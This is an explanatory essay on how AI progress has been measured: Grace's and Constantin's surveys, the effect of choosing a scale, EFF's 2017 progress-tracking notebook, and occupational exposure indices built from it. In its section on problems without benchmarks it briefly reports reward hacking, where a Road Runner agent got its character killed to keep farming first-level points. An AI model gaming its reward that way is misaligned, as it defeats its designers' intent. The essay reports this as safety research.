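In a 2020 research agenda for forecasting AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that modelling AI progress was an ambitious goal that had "seen few efforts", and cited Brundage's paper and some simple extrapolations as examples. They considered how to evaluate overall progress perhaps the most important and most difficult question in the field. They listed collections of indicators, including Eckersley and Nasser's, as the most significant attempts so far, but dated the first concerted effort to a workshop held in 2020.

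The agenda is based on a Delphi study, in which experts first suggest questions and then rate them. The team invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings. They scored each question from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. These were the results for the questions closest to the missing record:

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to aggregate and report metrics | 4.09 | 4.31 |
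| How best to evaluate overall AI progress | 3.93 | 3.00 |
| How to model AI progress | 3.76 | 3.21 |
| Whether to focus on tasks or abilities | 3.22 | 2.38 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The question about aggregating and reporting metrics got the highest feasibility score, which fits the experience of the people who had compiled results. However, it appeared in a group about improving forecasts, so some experts may have understood it more narrowly. The question about choosing between tasks and abilities got the second-lowest score. Only 7 to 11 people rated each question, so small differences mean little, but the gap between these two is large.

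Six years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) made a different complaint, that "forecasting infrastructure is immature". The review, from the research organisation RAND, covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of the text, which the human authors then checked and revised.

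By this time organisations such as Epoch AI were tracking results continuously, so Sarma and colleagues were less concerned about a lack of data collection than about benchmarks losing their usefulness faster than people could replace them. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, and the test could barely distinguish between them.

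Companies also keep some of the most useful data private. To judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, Sarma and colleagues would want companies' internal productivity figures and their logs of who or what wrote each piece of code. By contrast, most of the scores that earlier compilers needed were in published papers.

The review also describes independent AI testing groups as fragmented and short of resources, given how fast companies develop new models. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to treat continuous testing as critical infrastructure and fund it steadily rather than through one-time grants.

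## The first comparisons across fields and the choice of scale

Individuals made the first broad comparisons of progress across fields, gathering the numbers by hand. Grace published one in 2013, and the blogger Sarah Constantin published another, *Performance Trends in AI*, in January 2017. Both took scores from contests, papers and websites and looked for trends field by field. They also had to choose a scale for each trend, and Constantin later withdrew a conclusion based on the scale chosen for image recognition.

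### Grace's six fields

Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. The aim was to learn how existing algorithms improve, as a guide to what might happen once AI systems could improve their own software. Grace called the result "a collection of first glances". The table below groups chess and Go as one field, game playing.

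| Field | Main evidence | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 5–15% a year | Nearly constant |
| Chess | Rating lists and older estimates | About 50 Elo points a year | About half the gain |
| Go | Matches against people, server ratings | About one stone a year | About half the gain |
| Factoring large numbers | Published records | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
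| Physics simulation | A report arguing for more funding | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half the gain |
| Mixed integer programming | Old and new versions of one program | Speed doubled yearly | Apparently constant |
| Machine learning | Contests and papers | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. The contests supply good data because the organisers time every program on every problem. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests, two years apart, and weighted each problem equally so that the slowest ones would not dominate. On average, the later time was 65% of the earlier one, a reduction of 19% per year. On randomly generated problems, times fell by 12% per year for the easier ones and 29% for the harder ones. Most of these figures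 are above the 5–15% in Grace's summary, which is therefore only a rough guide.

Progress looked much faster in results that people selected afterwards than in contests. In one collection, meant to illustrate the field's success, the time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Grace therefore trusted contests more than retrospective accounts, and warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others.

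This warning applies to mixed integer programming, which had come to Grace's attention because of its rapid progress. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. In tests on 1,852 real problems, successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial program, roughly doubled in speed every year between 1991 and 2007.

In Go, a handicap stone is an extra piece that the weaker player places on the board before the game. Programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In a yearly challenge against strong teenage players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point did not change for three years.

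The machine learning results were the least encouraging. The best reported accuracy at parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence) rose from 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93.2% by 2008. Grace also cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who thought in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were levelling off at 20–50%. The apparent plateau did not last, and five years later Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on recorded phone calls.

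### Separating algorithms from hardware

A program can improve because someone wrote better code or because it runs on a faster machine. The simplest way to tell these apart is to run old and new programs on the same machine, so that any gain comes from the algorithms. The SAT contests and the CPLEX tests worked roughly this way.

For chess and Go, Grace estimated the gain from faster hardware and subtracted it. On the Swedish chess list, for example, the average program gained about 120 points when the testers switched to faster computers in 2008. Subtracting that from the top rating's 303-point rise leaves roughly 180 points for the improvements in Rybka. Two other lists that had kept the same hardware also recorded a large jump at about that time, which supports attributing part of the rise to software. In Go, a program would on average win about 65% of its games against a copy of itself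 with half the computing power.

From such cases Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain. This estimate covers the middle of a wide range. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, improvements to a SAT solver that cut its running time by 10% each year contribute about 30% as much as hardware, while improvements that double a program's speed every year contribute twice as much as hardware. The physics figures came from people seeking funds for simulations, and there was no estimate for machine learning. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50–100% figure "with low confidence".

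Grace suggested running historical algorithms on modern machines to get a firmer answer. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared solvers from 1996–2003 running on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016–2019 running on a 1999 computer. It found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

In machine learning, later researchers fixed a level of performance and measured how much computation it took to train a system to reach it. OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the computation needed for a given level of language model capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates ranged from no change to fiftyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the gains it could explain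 to two changes that help more as computation grows, so there may be no single rate to compare with hardware improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that published estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

### Constantin's survey of deep learning

Constantin wanted to know how much deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had improved performance. It had clearly produced a jump in image and speech recognition. The jump in speech came in 2011, and accuracy had kept rising since. But Constantin thought machines were still far from human accuracy in speech, despite Microsoft's 2016 announcement about phone calls.

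Constantin credited most of the progress in games to computing power. Chess ratings had risen in a roughly straight line, apart from the jump in 2008. Giraffe, a deep learning chess program from 2015, was rated only 2412, about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier Go programs, but it also used far more hardware and data.

Constantin found no sign of a jump in performance on language tasks. Translation contests use a metric called BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The best score for Arabic to English was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012, while Chinese to English rose from 0.30 to 0.32. It was unclear whether neural networks had raised BLEU scores, although human judges rated Google's new neural translations 60–87% better than its old ones. On analogy questions from the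 US college entrance exam, programs that didn't use deep learning had gradually reached the level of an average applicant. Question answering had improved fairly steadily, and the neural networks that arrived in 2014 were not a sudden jump over the best methods of 2013.

Constantin concluded that deep learning had not beaten the existing trend in language or strategy games, and speculated that it might suit images and sounds better than symbols. Later results overturned this. In 2017 a new type of neural network, the Transformer, outperformed an earlier neural system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training computation, by OpenAI's estimate. GPT-4, a language model built on the Transformer, scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. Lc0, the chess program that passed 3600 points on the Swedish list that year, also relies on a neural network. Constantin had described the available results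 fairly, but a few years of scores were not enough to predict what the method could do with more data and computation.

### ImageNet on three scales

Constantin wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction at the top of the post. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink as it approaches that limit. When Constantin used the logarithm of the error rate instead, progress on ImageNet looked roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012.

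The winning error rates in ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) are enough to check this. If e is the share of pictures that the winner got wrong, the three scales are

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e, \qquad \text{log error} = -\ln e, \qquad \text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The minus sign makes the log error score rise as systems improve, and each halving of the error rate adds 0.69 to it. Log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 88% accuracy that ratio is about 7.3, so the log-odds is 1.99.

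| Year | Error | Accuracy | Log error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | 72% | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| 2011 | 26% | 74% | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 2012 | 16% | 84% | 1.83 | 1.66 |
| 2013 | 12% | 88% | 2.12 | 1.99 |
| 2014 | 7% | 93% | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 3.51 | 3.48 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 3.77 | 3.75 |

The winners' error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 12% in 2013 and 3% in 2016. Measured by accuracy, progress slowed by almost half, from a gain of 16 percentage points in the first period to 9 in the second. Progress sped up on the log error scale, because errors fell by a factor of 2.3 and then by a factor of 4, which raised the score by 0.85 and then by 1.39. The gain in log-odds also grew, from about 1.0 to about 1.5.

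The choice of years also matters. If the two periods are 2011–2014 and 2014–2017, progress slows on all three scales. The log error gain, for example, falls from 1.31 to 1.11. Constantin was right that the original claim depended on using accuracy, but the slower pace after 2015 doesn't depend on the scale. The first two steps in the table are a little less certain because the organisers changed the categories in 2011 and 2012, but *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) treats the results as comparable because the number of categories and pictures stayed the same.

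Some slowdowns remain even after taking a logarithm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Constantin also examined, the best error rate roughly halved within five years, from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4%. More than ten years later, in early 2017, it was 0.21%, so it had not quite halved again.

The log scales are also based on the assumption that a perfect system would make no errors. Suppose that 1% of the ImageNet pictures had wrong labels, so that a system that classified every picture correctly would still have a measured error rate of 1%. The raw error rate fell by about a third, from 3.6% in 2015 to 2.3% in 2017, but the avoidable error rate would have halved, from 2.6% to 1.3%. When systems are close to the lowest achievable error rate, a small mistake in estimating that rate can greatly change the apparent rate of progress.

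Log error and log-odds are nearly identical at high accuracy, as the last rows of the table show, but they differ at low accuracy. Going from 1% to 2% accuracy adds 0.01 to the log error score but 0.70 to the log-odds. Log-odds is therefore more useful for a hard new test on which systems are only starting to get answers right.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings already have a logarithm built in. Rearranging the formula for a player's expected score, E, gives the rating lead, d, that goes with it:

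$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

This is log-odds in different units. A lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, and a lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, roughly the rate that Grace found:

| Years | Elo lead | Expected score | Odds against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 250 | 81% | 4.2 to 1 |
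| 10 | 500 | 95% | 18 to 1 |
| 15 | 750 | 98.7% | 75 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 316 to 1 |

The columns all describe the same program, but its improvement is steady in Elo points, slows down in expected score, and speeds up in odds.

Grace had made the general point in 2013 that whenever progress slows by one measure, it accelerates by some other. This is true of any series that keeps rising, because stretching the upper part of the scale enough turns shrinking gains into growing ones. Chess offers another pair of measures. Grace cites an estimate that a program must run six times faster to look one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately. A program that runs 36 times faster therefore examines 36 times as many positions but looks ahead only one more move by each side.

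### Human-normalised scores

Elo needs opponents, so it doesn't work for single-player video games. Points don't help much either, since a thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and trivial in another. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that random play is 0% and a chosen human player, often a professional games tester, is 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{system} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

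If random play earns 200 points, the human earns 1,200 and the system earns 1,700, the system's score is 1,500/1,000, or 150%.

A researcher who wants one number for many games must then combine these percentages, and the choice of method makes a large difference. Suppose a system scores 0%, 40%, 90%, 120% and 2,500% on five games. Its mean of 550% would make it seem far better than people, but its median, the middle score, is 90%, and it beats the human on only two of the five games. The scale sets human level at 100% but has no upper limit, so a single game can dominate the mean.

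Very high percentages can also come from a weak human score. If random play earns 20 points and the human only 30, a system with 130 points gets 1,100%, because every 10 points above random play count as 100%.

The median avoids this problem but can stay the same when a system improves. If the system in the example doubles its best score to 5,000%, the mean rises to 1,050% and the median stays at 90%. If it instead reaches 50% on the game it could not play at all, the mean rises only to 560% and the median again doesn't change, although many researchers would consider this the more important advance. It is safer to publish the score for every game, or at least the number of games on which the system beats the human.

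Constantin reproduced a chart by Brundage in which Atari scores seemed to grow exponentially, and pointed out that the same growth could be linear on a scale like Elo. A steep curve of human-normalised scores is therefore weak evidence that AI progressed faster on Atari than in chess.

### What could justify a scale

Some claims about progress don't depend on the choice of scale. Replacing accuracy with its logarithm doesn't change which of two systems did better, whether the record rose this year, or how many months one lab took to match another's score. But it can change whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down, and which of two fields appears to be moving faster, so claims about these need a reason for the scale used.

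One possible reason is that equal gains on the scale are about equally useful. Grace argues that one more point of accuracy in machine translation is worth much more at 90% than at 30%. This can happen when a job consists of many independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of about 34 steps. At 99%, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.5% to about 138. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the job, so log error is a sensible scale for someone who wants to give the system longer jobs.

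Other users may have no use for the extra reliability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who work with AI coding tools. The first checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time, so the benefit stops growing as the success rate nears 100%. The second wants the tool to complete the longest possible task with a tolerable risk of failure, and that length has no obvious limit. Someone who only wants to beat the world chess champion gains nothing from further Elo points, because a cheap phone can already do it. Someone who wants to replace a person at sorting ImageNet pictures might see no benefit in an error rate below about 5%, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives as the rate for a trained human.

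The choice of scale can even reverse a conclusion about whether a lead is growing or shrinking. Suppose an expensive model gets 5% of answers wrong and a cheap one 10%, and a few years later they get 0.25% and 1% wrong. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 5 points to 0.75, but the cheap model has gone from making twice as many errors as the expensive one to making four times as many. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any metric with an upper limit, the gap between a developer whose computing budget grows exponentially and one with a fixed budget eventually vanishes, provided that hardware and algorithms keep improving for both. The gap often persists on metrics without a limit. A government that relied on accuracy alone might conclude that restricting a rival's access to chips only delays it, while one that looked at error ratios might expect a lasting lead.

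A second reason to choose a scale is that progress measured on it has a regular relationship with what goes into the research. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), convert benchmark scores to log-odds because earlier work found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as computation multiplies. Log-odds turns that curve into a straight line, which is easier to extend and to compare with spending. Grace thought the right measure of output for studying whether AI could speed up its own development was probably whichever one people use for the inputs.

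But equal steps on a scale that makes progress regular aren't necessarily equally valuable. By one widely used estimate of how language models improve with training, which Fogelson and colleagues cite, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation. That multiple is the same whether the error falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, but a medical tool may become usable only after the second improvement. Forecasters and buyers can therefore have good reasons to plot the same scores on different scales, and someone compiling the scores can serve both by storing the raw scores along with the results for random play and for people.

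## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's AI Progress Measurement Project

Grace's report and Constantin's post each recorded the scores available when they were written, and nobody was responsible for adding later ones. In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) launched a collection that incorporated both and that anyone could add to. Its makers stopped updating it by the end of the year, but economists still use its list of AI applications to study which jobs AI might affect.

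### Why a digital rights group began it

EFF is a non-profit that has campaigned for privacy and other digital rights since 1990. In May 2016 Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, and a colleague discussed AI with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker looking for ways to support policy work on AI's long-term effects. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), EFF then considered AI safety "an experimental area". Much of the conversation was about computer security, such as how to stop thieves from copying an AI program, and the notes don't mention tracking test scores.

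That November the funder awarded EFF $199,000 for preliminary work led by Eckersley on policy questions related to AI progress. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

When EFF launched the project, it said it wanted to know which types of AI it should start dealing with on legal, political and safety grounds. It had found no good single place to look up the state of the art, let alone a list of the problems still too hard to have a benchmark. In a shorter announcement, *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley called it a pilot project to find the ratio of hype to real progress. Asked when human-level AI would arrive, Eckersley and Nasser replied that they didn't know and that the project was not meant to answer that question.

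Yomna Nasser built the collection with Eckersley, and Yann Bayle, Owain Evans, Gennie Gebhart and Dustin Schwenk contributed to it. They started from eight existing sources: Grace's report, Constantin's post, the Swedish chess ratings, Rodrigo Benenson's website of computer vision results, Gabriel Synnaeve's list of speech recognition scores, a set of measurements that Brundage had gathered with Jack Clark, a survey of systems that answer questions about pictures, and a comparison of reading tests. The team used research papers to fill gaps in these sources.

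### From a paper to a graph

The project produced a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text with program code and redraws its charts when someone runs it. Its entries form a tree with *problems*, important kinds of task that software might learn, at the top. A problem can have subproblems, either simpler cases or steps towards solving it. Each problem can have any number of benchmarks, which Eckersley and Nasser called *metrics*, and each benchmark has a list of measurements.

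Problems also have tags. Some name a field, such as "vision" or "safety", and three compare the problem with human ability:

- "agi" means that the majority of capable people can do it, so an artificial general intelligence could too.
- "super" means that only the very best people, or whole organisations, can do it.
- "verysuper" means that neither people nor organisations can do it yet.

Eckersley and Nasser called human performance "a very arbitrary standard", and applying it took some judgement. They classed some problems in reading scientific papers as superhuman because so few people can follow papers across many fields. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. They left the "agi" tag off this problem because people are only partly resistant to it themselves, and gave addiction as an example.

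Google's 2016 paper on neural translation reported BLEU scores of 39.92 for English to French and 26.3 for English to German. (The notebook multiplies BLEU by 100, so 39.92 is about 0.40 on the scale Constantin used.) Each language pair has its own benchmark, so the paper produced two measurements. A contributor entered each one as a line of code with the date, the score, a short name for the system and a link to the paper. The rules called for the date of the paper's first public version, here 26 September 2016, even if later revisions repeated the result.

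The notebook then added a row to a table and a point to a chart. The French score beat the previous best of 39.2, from July. It remained the best score for four months, until another paper reported 40.56.

People entered many of the vision and language results by hand. For Atari games, the team wrote a scraper, a program that extracts data automatically, and fed it tables pasted from papers. Another scraper collected results from Benenson's site, and someone edited them by hand. Outsiders could submit changes through GitHub, a website for sharing and jointly editing code. At first they had to install the notebook on their own computers or use an online copy that garbled some characters. A later version had an edit link beside every table. The notebook also exported all its data to a single file so that other people could build their own charts.

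### What it contained

By late August 2017 Eckersley and Nasser had collected 57 problems, 129 benchmarks and 1,636 measurements. They marked 61 of the benchmarks, nearly half, as solved, but most of these were Atari games, which made up 58 of the benchmarks and 46 of the solved ones. Another three solved benchmarks, on privacy and fairness, had no scores and just linked to a paper describing a method. Of the remaining 68 benchmarks, only 12 were solved.

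Atari games probably account for most of the measurements too. *Alien*, *Amidar* and *Assault* have 20 each, and if the other games have about as many, the total is more than 1,000 of the 1,636.

Here are some of the other results. "Unmarked" means that the notebook has a question mark instead of a verdict.

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Best by August 2017 | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in 10 categories | 80.0% right, 2011 | 96.5%, 2015 | Yes |
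| CIFAR-100, the same with 100 categories | 54.2% right, 2012 | 77.3%, 2016 | Unmarked |
| VQA 1.0, open questions about photographs | 58.2% right, 2015 | 66.5%, 2016 | No |
| Switchboard, phone calls | 8.0% word errors, 2015 | 5.5%, 2017 | Yes |
| CHiME, speech with real background noise | 67.9% word errors, 2014 | 21.8%, 2015 | Unmarked |
| English to French | BLEU 37.0, 2014 | 41.3, 2017 | No |
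| English to German | BLEU 20.7, 2014 | 26.4, 2017 | No |
| bAbI, simple reading questions, 10,000 training examples per type | 93.3% right, 2015 | 99.7%, 2016 | Yes |
| SQuAD, questions about encyclopedia passages | F1 80.4, 2016 | 84.9, 2017 | Unmarked |

(F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.)

Programs were much better at naming what was in a picture than at answering questions about it, and even the question-answering scores overstated how well they understood pictures. On a version of VQA with artificial scenes, a program given only the question answered 57% correctly, while the best program given the picture as well got 70%, so much of that score could be achieved by guessing likely answers from the wording. A revised test with photographs made such guessing less useful, and a method that had scored 66.5% on the original got 62.3% on the new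 one.

Programs played most of the Atari games better than people, but failed at some, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. The tables also show how much a score can depend on how a game begins. DeepMind's DQN scored 3,069 points on *Alien* in the paper that made it famous. A paper published seven months later reports 1,620 points for the same algorithm when each game began with a random number of idle moves, and 634 when it began from a position taken from an expert's game. A chart that mixed these conditions could show a large gain or loss even if the algorithm had not changed.

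The project counted five of the ten speech benchmarks as solved, including the harder half of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, where the best system still got 12.5% of words wrong. Background noise was still a serious obstacle. A system called Deep Speech 2 got 3.3% of words wrong on clean CHiME recordings and 21.8% wrong on those with real noise. That was still a great improvement on its predecessor, which had got 67.9% wrong on the noisy recordings a year earlier.

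**Translation.** For French, the neural systems of 2014 did about as well as the older method of matching phrases, and clearly passed it only in 2016. The German scores appear to rise more abruptly, with the best result going from 20.7 in July 2016 to 26.3 two months later. However, that table has only six results, so some of the flat stretch before the jump may be due to papers that nobody entered.

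Programs solved the bAbI reading comprehension test when they could train on 10,000 examples of each type of question, but not when they had only 1,000. The best score with 1,000 examples was 93.6%, from 2015. It helped to specify the training data as well as the question set, because this difference would otherwise have been missed.

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence supplied its own scores for a system called Aristo on science questions from real school exams. On multiple-choice questions without diagrams, Aristo got 61% right at elementary level and 58% at middle school level. With diagrams, it got 36% and 34%. The scores came from a single point in time, so they could not show a trend.

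### Problems without a benchmark

The notebook listed 34 problems with no benchmark of their own. Ten of these were headings, such as "Vision", whose subproblems had benchmarks. The other 24 had no benchmarks at all, and included learning from a single example, recognising when an answer is uncertain, and learning a new task without forgetting an old one.

The list also included transfer learning, which means applying what was learned in one setting to another. A note in the code suggests testing whether a program can play the arcade game *Galaga* well after training on a different shooting game, *Xenon 2*. But Eckersley and Nasser thought such ideas needed more precise definitions before they could count as benchmarks. They did enter one benchmark, perhaps half in jest, for the wider problem of building general systems. It required a single system to solve every other solved problem in the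 notebook.

Safety had the largest gap. Of the 11 problems with a safety tag, 10 had no benchmark, including avoiding harmful side effects, exploring without causing a catastrophe, and resisting inputs designed to fool a system. The eleventh, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, had five benchmarks, but the team had not yet imported any scores for them. The notebook therefore could not show whether AI was becoming safer, although it had detailed data on how well AI played Atari games.

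Published scores exist only where researchers have already built tests. The EFF's list of missing benchmarks made this bias visible and showed researchers which benchmarks to build. The list is weaker evidence about what tests existed in 2017, because the EFF warned that a benchmark might be missing only from its notebook.

Some of the safety problems already had concrete examples. In the game *Road Runner*, a program could learn to get its character killed to stay on the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The notebook described an experiment in which human oversight prevented this, but it had no scores over time to show whether systems were getting better at avoiding such behaviour.

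### Errors and omissions

Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged that for roughly the first 100 measurements, about 6% of the total, they had not checked which version of a paper first reported the result, so some of those dates may be too early or too late. An error of a few months hardly matters to a ten-year chess trend, but it could change who appears to have led in speech recognition in 2016, when records were broken every few months. Results from one Microsoft speech paper appear under both October and December of that year. The project's rules allowed a separate date if a revision had improved the score, but the table doesn't show whether that happened here.

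The import from Benenson's site left a larger gap. The program's log lists 34 skipped results, all of them mean average precision scores for detecting objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The program may have been unable to handle that metric, though the log contains no explanation. The skipped results, which were not charted, include those of R-CNN, the neural network that transformed object detection after the contest had ended. It scored 53.7 on the 2010 test, compared with 40.4 for a method from the year before R-CNN.

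Some tests changed too much from year to year to show a trend. In the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, judges rated the plausibility of answers to a set of questions that changed every year. The best score was 89% in 2014, 83% in 2015 and 90% in 2016. A chatbot called Rose fell from 89% to 75% in a single year, more likely because the questions were harder than because the program had got so much worse. Eckersley and Nasser proposed putting each year's questions to the best chatbots of earlier years, so that scores could be compared over time.

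The data contains a few mistakes. *Pitfall!* appears twice among the Atari games under different spellings, and a misspelt "language" tag became a separate category. Among the SQuAD results, two pairs of different systems have identical scores to three decimal places on both of the test's metrics, which looks like a copying error. None of these would change the overall picture much, but a second person checking each entry would probably catch them.

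When asked why a dataset was missing, Eckersley and Nasser said there were "a tiny number of us" and invited the questioner to add it. They also wanted to record the speed and efficiency of training, as Brundage had recommended, but needed someone else to organise the data. They hoped the notebook would become a self-sustaining community effort with support from several organisations.

### When updates stopped

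According to a notice on EFF's archived copy, the project was active during 2017 and nobody has updated it since. The notice gives no reason. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, an automatically generated index page, dates the last change to the project's code to about 2021, so someone may have edited the files after 2017, but it doesn't show what changed or whether any new scores were added.

Outsiders were slow to notice that the dataset had stopped growing. In 2018, Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* still called it the dataset to use for forecasting AI trends. New results went into later collections, such as Papers with Code and the AI Index.

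### Linking AI progress to jobs

The project's most lasting use was in labour economics. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, worked with the business school researchers Manav Raj and Robert Seamans to link the project's data to occupations. Felten had been a deputy chief technology officer of the United States, and EFF's staff had suggested him as a useful contact on AI policy during the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy.

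Earlier researchers had mostly asked experts which jobs machines could do. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017), in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, wanted to start from measured progress instead. Their method had four steps:

1. They sorted EFF's benchmarks into 16 categories, such as image recognition, and estimated how fast each was improving. They scaled each benchmark, calculated its progress from the logarithm of its error rate, and combined the results within the category.
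2. They made a table of how strongly each category relates to each of 52 abilities, such as understanding speech or keeping one's hands steady. The abilities come from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what every occupation requires. Computer science PhD students helped to fill in the table.
3. For each occupation, they added up the effects of AI progress on all 52 abilities, giving more weight to those that O\*NET rates as important and prevalent in that job.
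4. They averaged the occupation scores within each industry according to how many people worked in each job.

ImageNet can illustrate the first step. Its winning error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, which raises the log error score by 2.05, or about 0.41 a year. This scale avoids the problem that misled Constantin. But when EFF had little or no data on a category, Felten and colleagues set its progress to zero, which treated a gap in the record as a lack of progress. The notebook had many such gaps.

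To test the scores, they checked whether the government planned to rewrite the official definitions of the occupations that AI had supposedly affected most. The correlation of 0.07 was statistically significant but is very weak support, since it accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation. The published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), uses the same kind of check for progress between 2010 and 2015.

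The 2017 draft reported a correlation of −0.17 between AI impact and wages, and cautiously suggested that AI might be lowering pay. *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019) used a new version of the measure and found a small rise in wages in affected occupations, mainly in those that require more software skills. Neither analysis found an overall change in employment. Because the sign of the wage effect changed between versions, neither estimate is strong evidence of what AI did to pay in those years.

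### From progress to exposure

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) built the measure that most later researchers know, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. They kept ten of EFF's categories, choosing those with recorded progress since 2010, but weighted them equally regardless of how fast each had improved.

For each pair of an application i and an ability j, workers on the online job platform Mechanical Turk supplied ratings that became a relatedness score, x, between 0 and 1. Adding the scores for all ten applications gives the ability's exposure, A. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over its abilities:

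$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

Here L is how prevalent the ability is in occupation k and I is how important it is, each divided by its highest possible value. As a made-up example, suppose a job used only two abilities, understanding speech, with an exposure of 6, and lifting, with an exposure of 2. If L × I is 0.8 for speech and 0.2 for lifting, the job's exposure is 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2. With the weights reversed, it is 2.8. Finally, Felten and colleagues rescaled the scores across occupations so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.

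The division in the formula was new. Without it, jobs that need many abilities score high simply because there is more to add up. Before the division, surgeons ranked third and physicists fourth. Afterward, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, close to the average, because surgeons also rely on many physical abilities that have little to do with AI.

The most exposed occupations were genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries, and the least exposed were dancers and fitness trainers. Transport industries were among the most affected in the 2017 draft's simulations of further progress, but in 2021 road haulage and support work for railways were among the 20 least exposed industries. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the two exercises addressed somewhat different questions and used different ratings and formulas. The reversal shows how much the results can depend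 on choices unrelated to AI's actual progress.

A high "exposure" score means only that AI is related to the abilities a job requires. Felten and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would take over the work or help people do it.

EFF's choices carried over into the measure in odd ways. One of the ten applications is recognising instrumental music tracks, which counts as much in the formula as language modelling does. In the notebook, this was a single benchmark with four results, based on a dataset from a paper by Bayle, one of the project's contributors. Writing computer programs is not among the ten. EFF listed it in 2017 as "a very unsolved problem", but language models have since become good at it.

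The effect on the rankings is probably small. After the release of ChatGPT, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) recalculated the scores with the weight of every application except language modelling set to zero. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones. Telemarketers moved to the top, followed by university teachers of literature, languages and history. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed.

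The near-perfect correlation suggests that the choice of applications matters little, but it also shows that the measure can barely distinguish the effects of better translation from those of better image recognition. All ten applications are most closely related to mental abilities, so the measure mainly separates office work from physical work. It would rank jobs in nearly the same order whether AI had improved quickly or not at all since 2017.

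### What later researchers did with it
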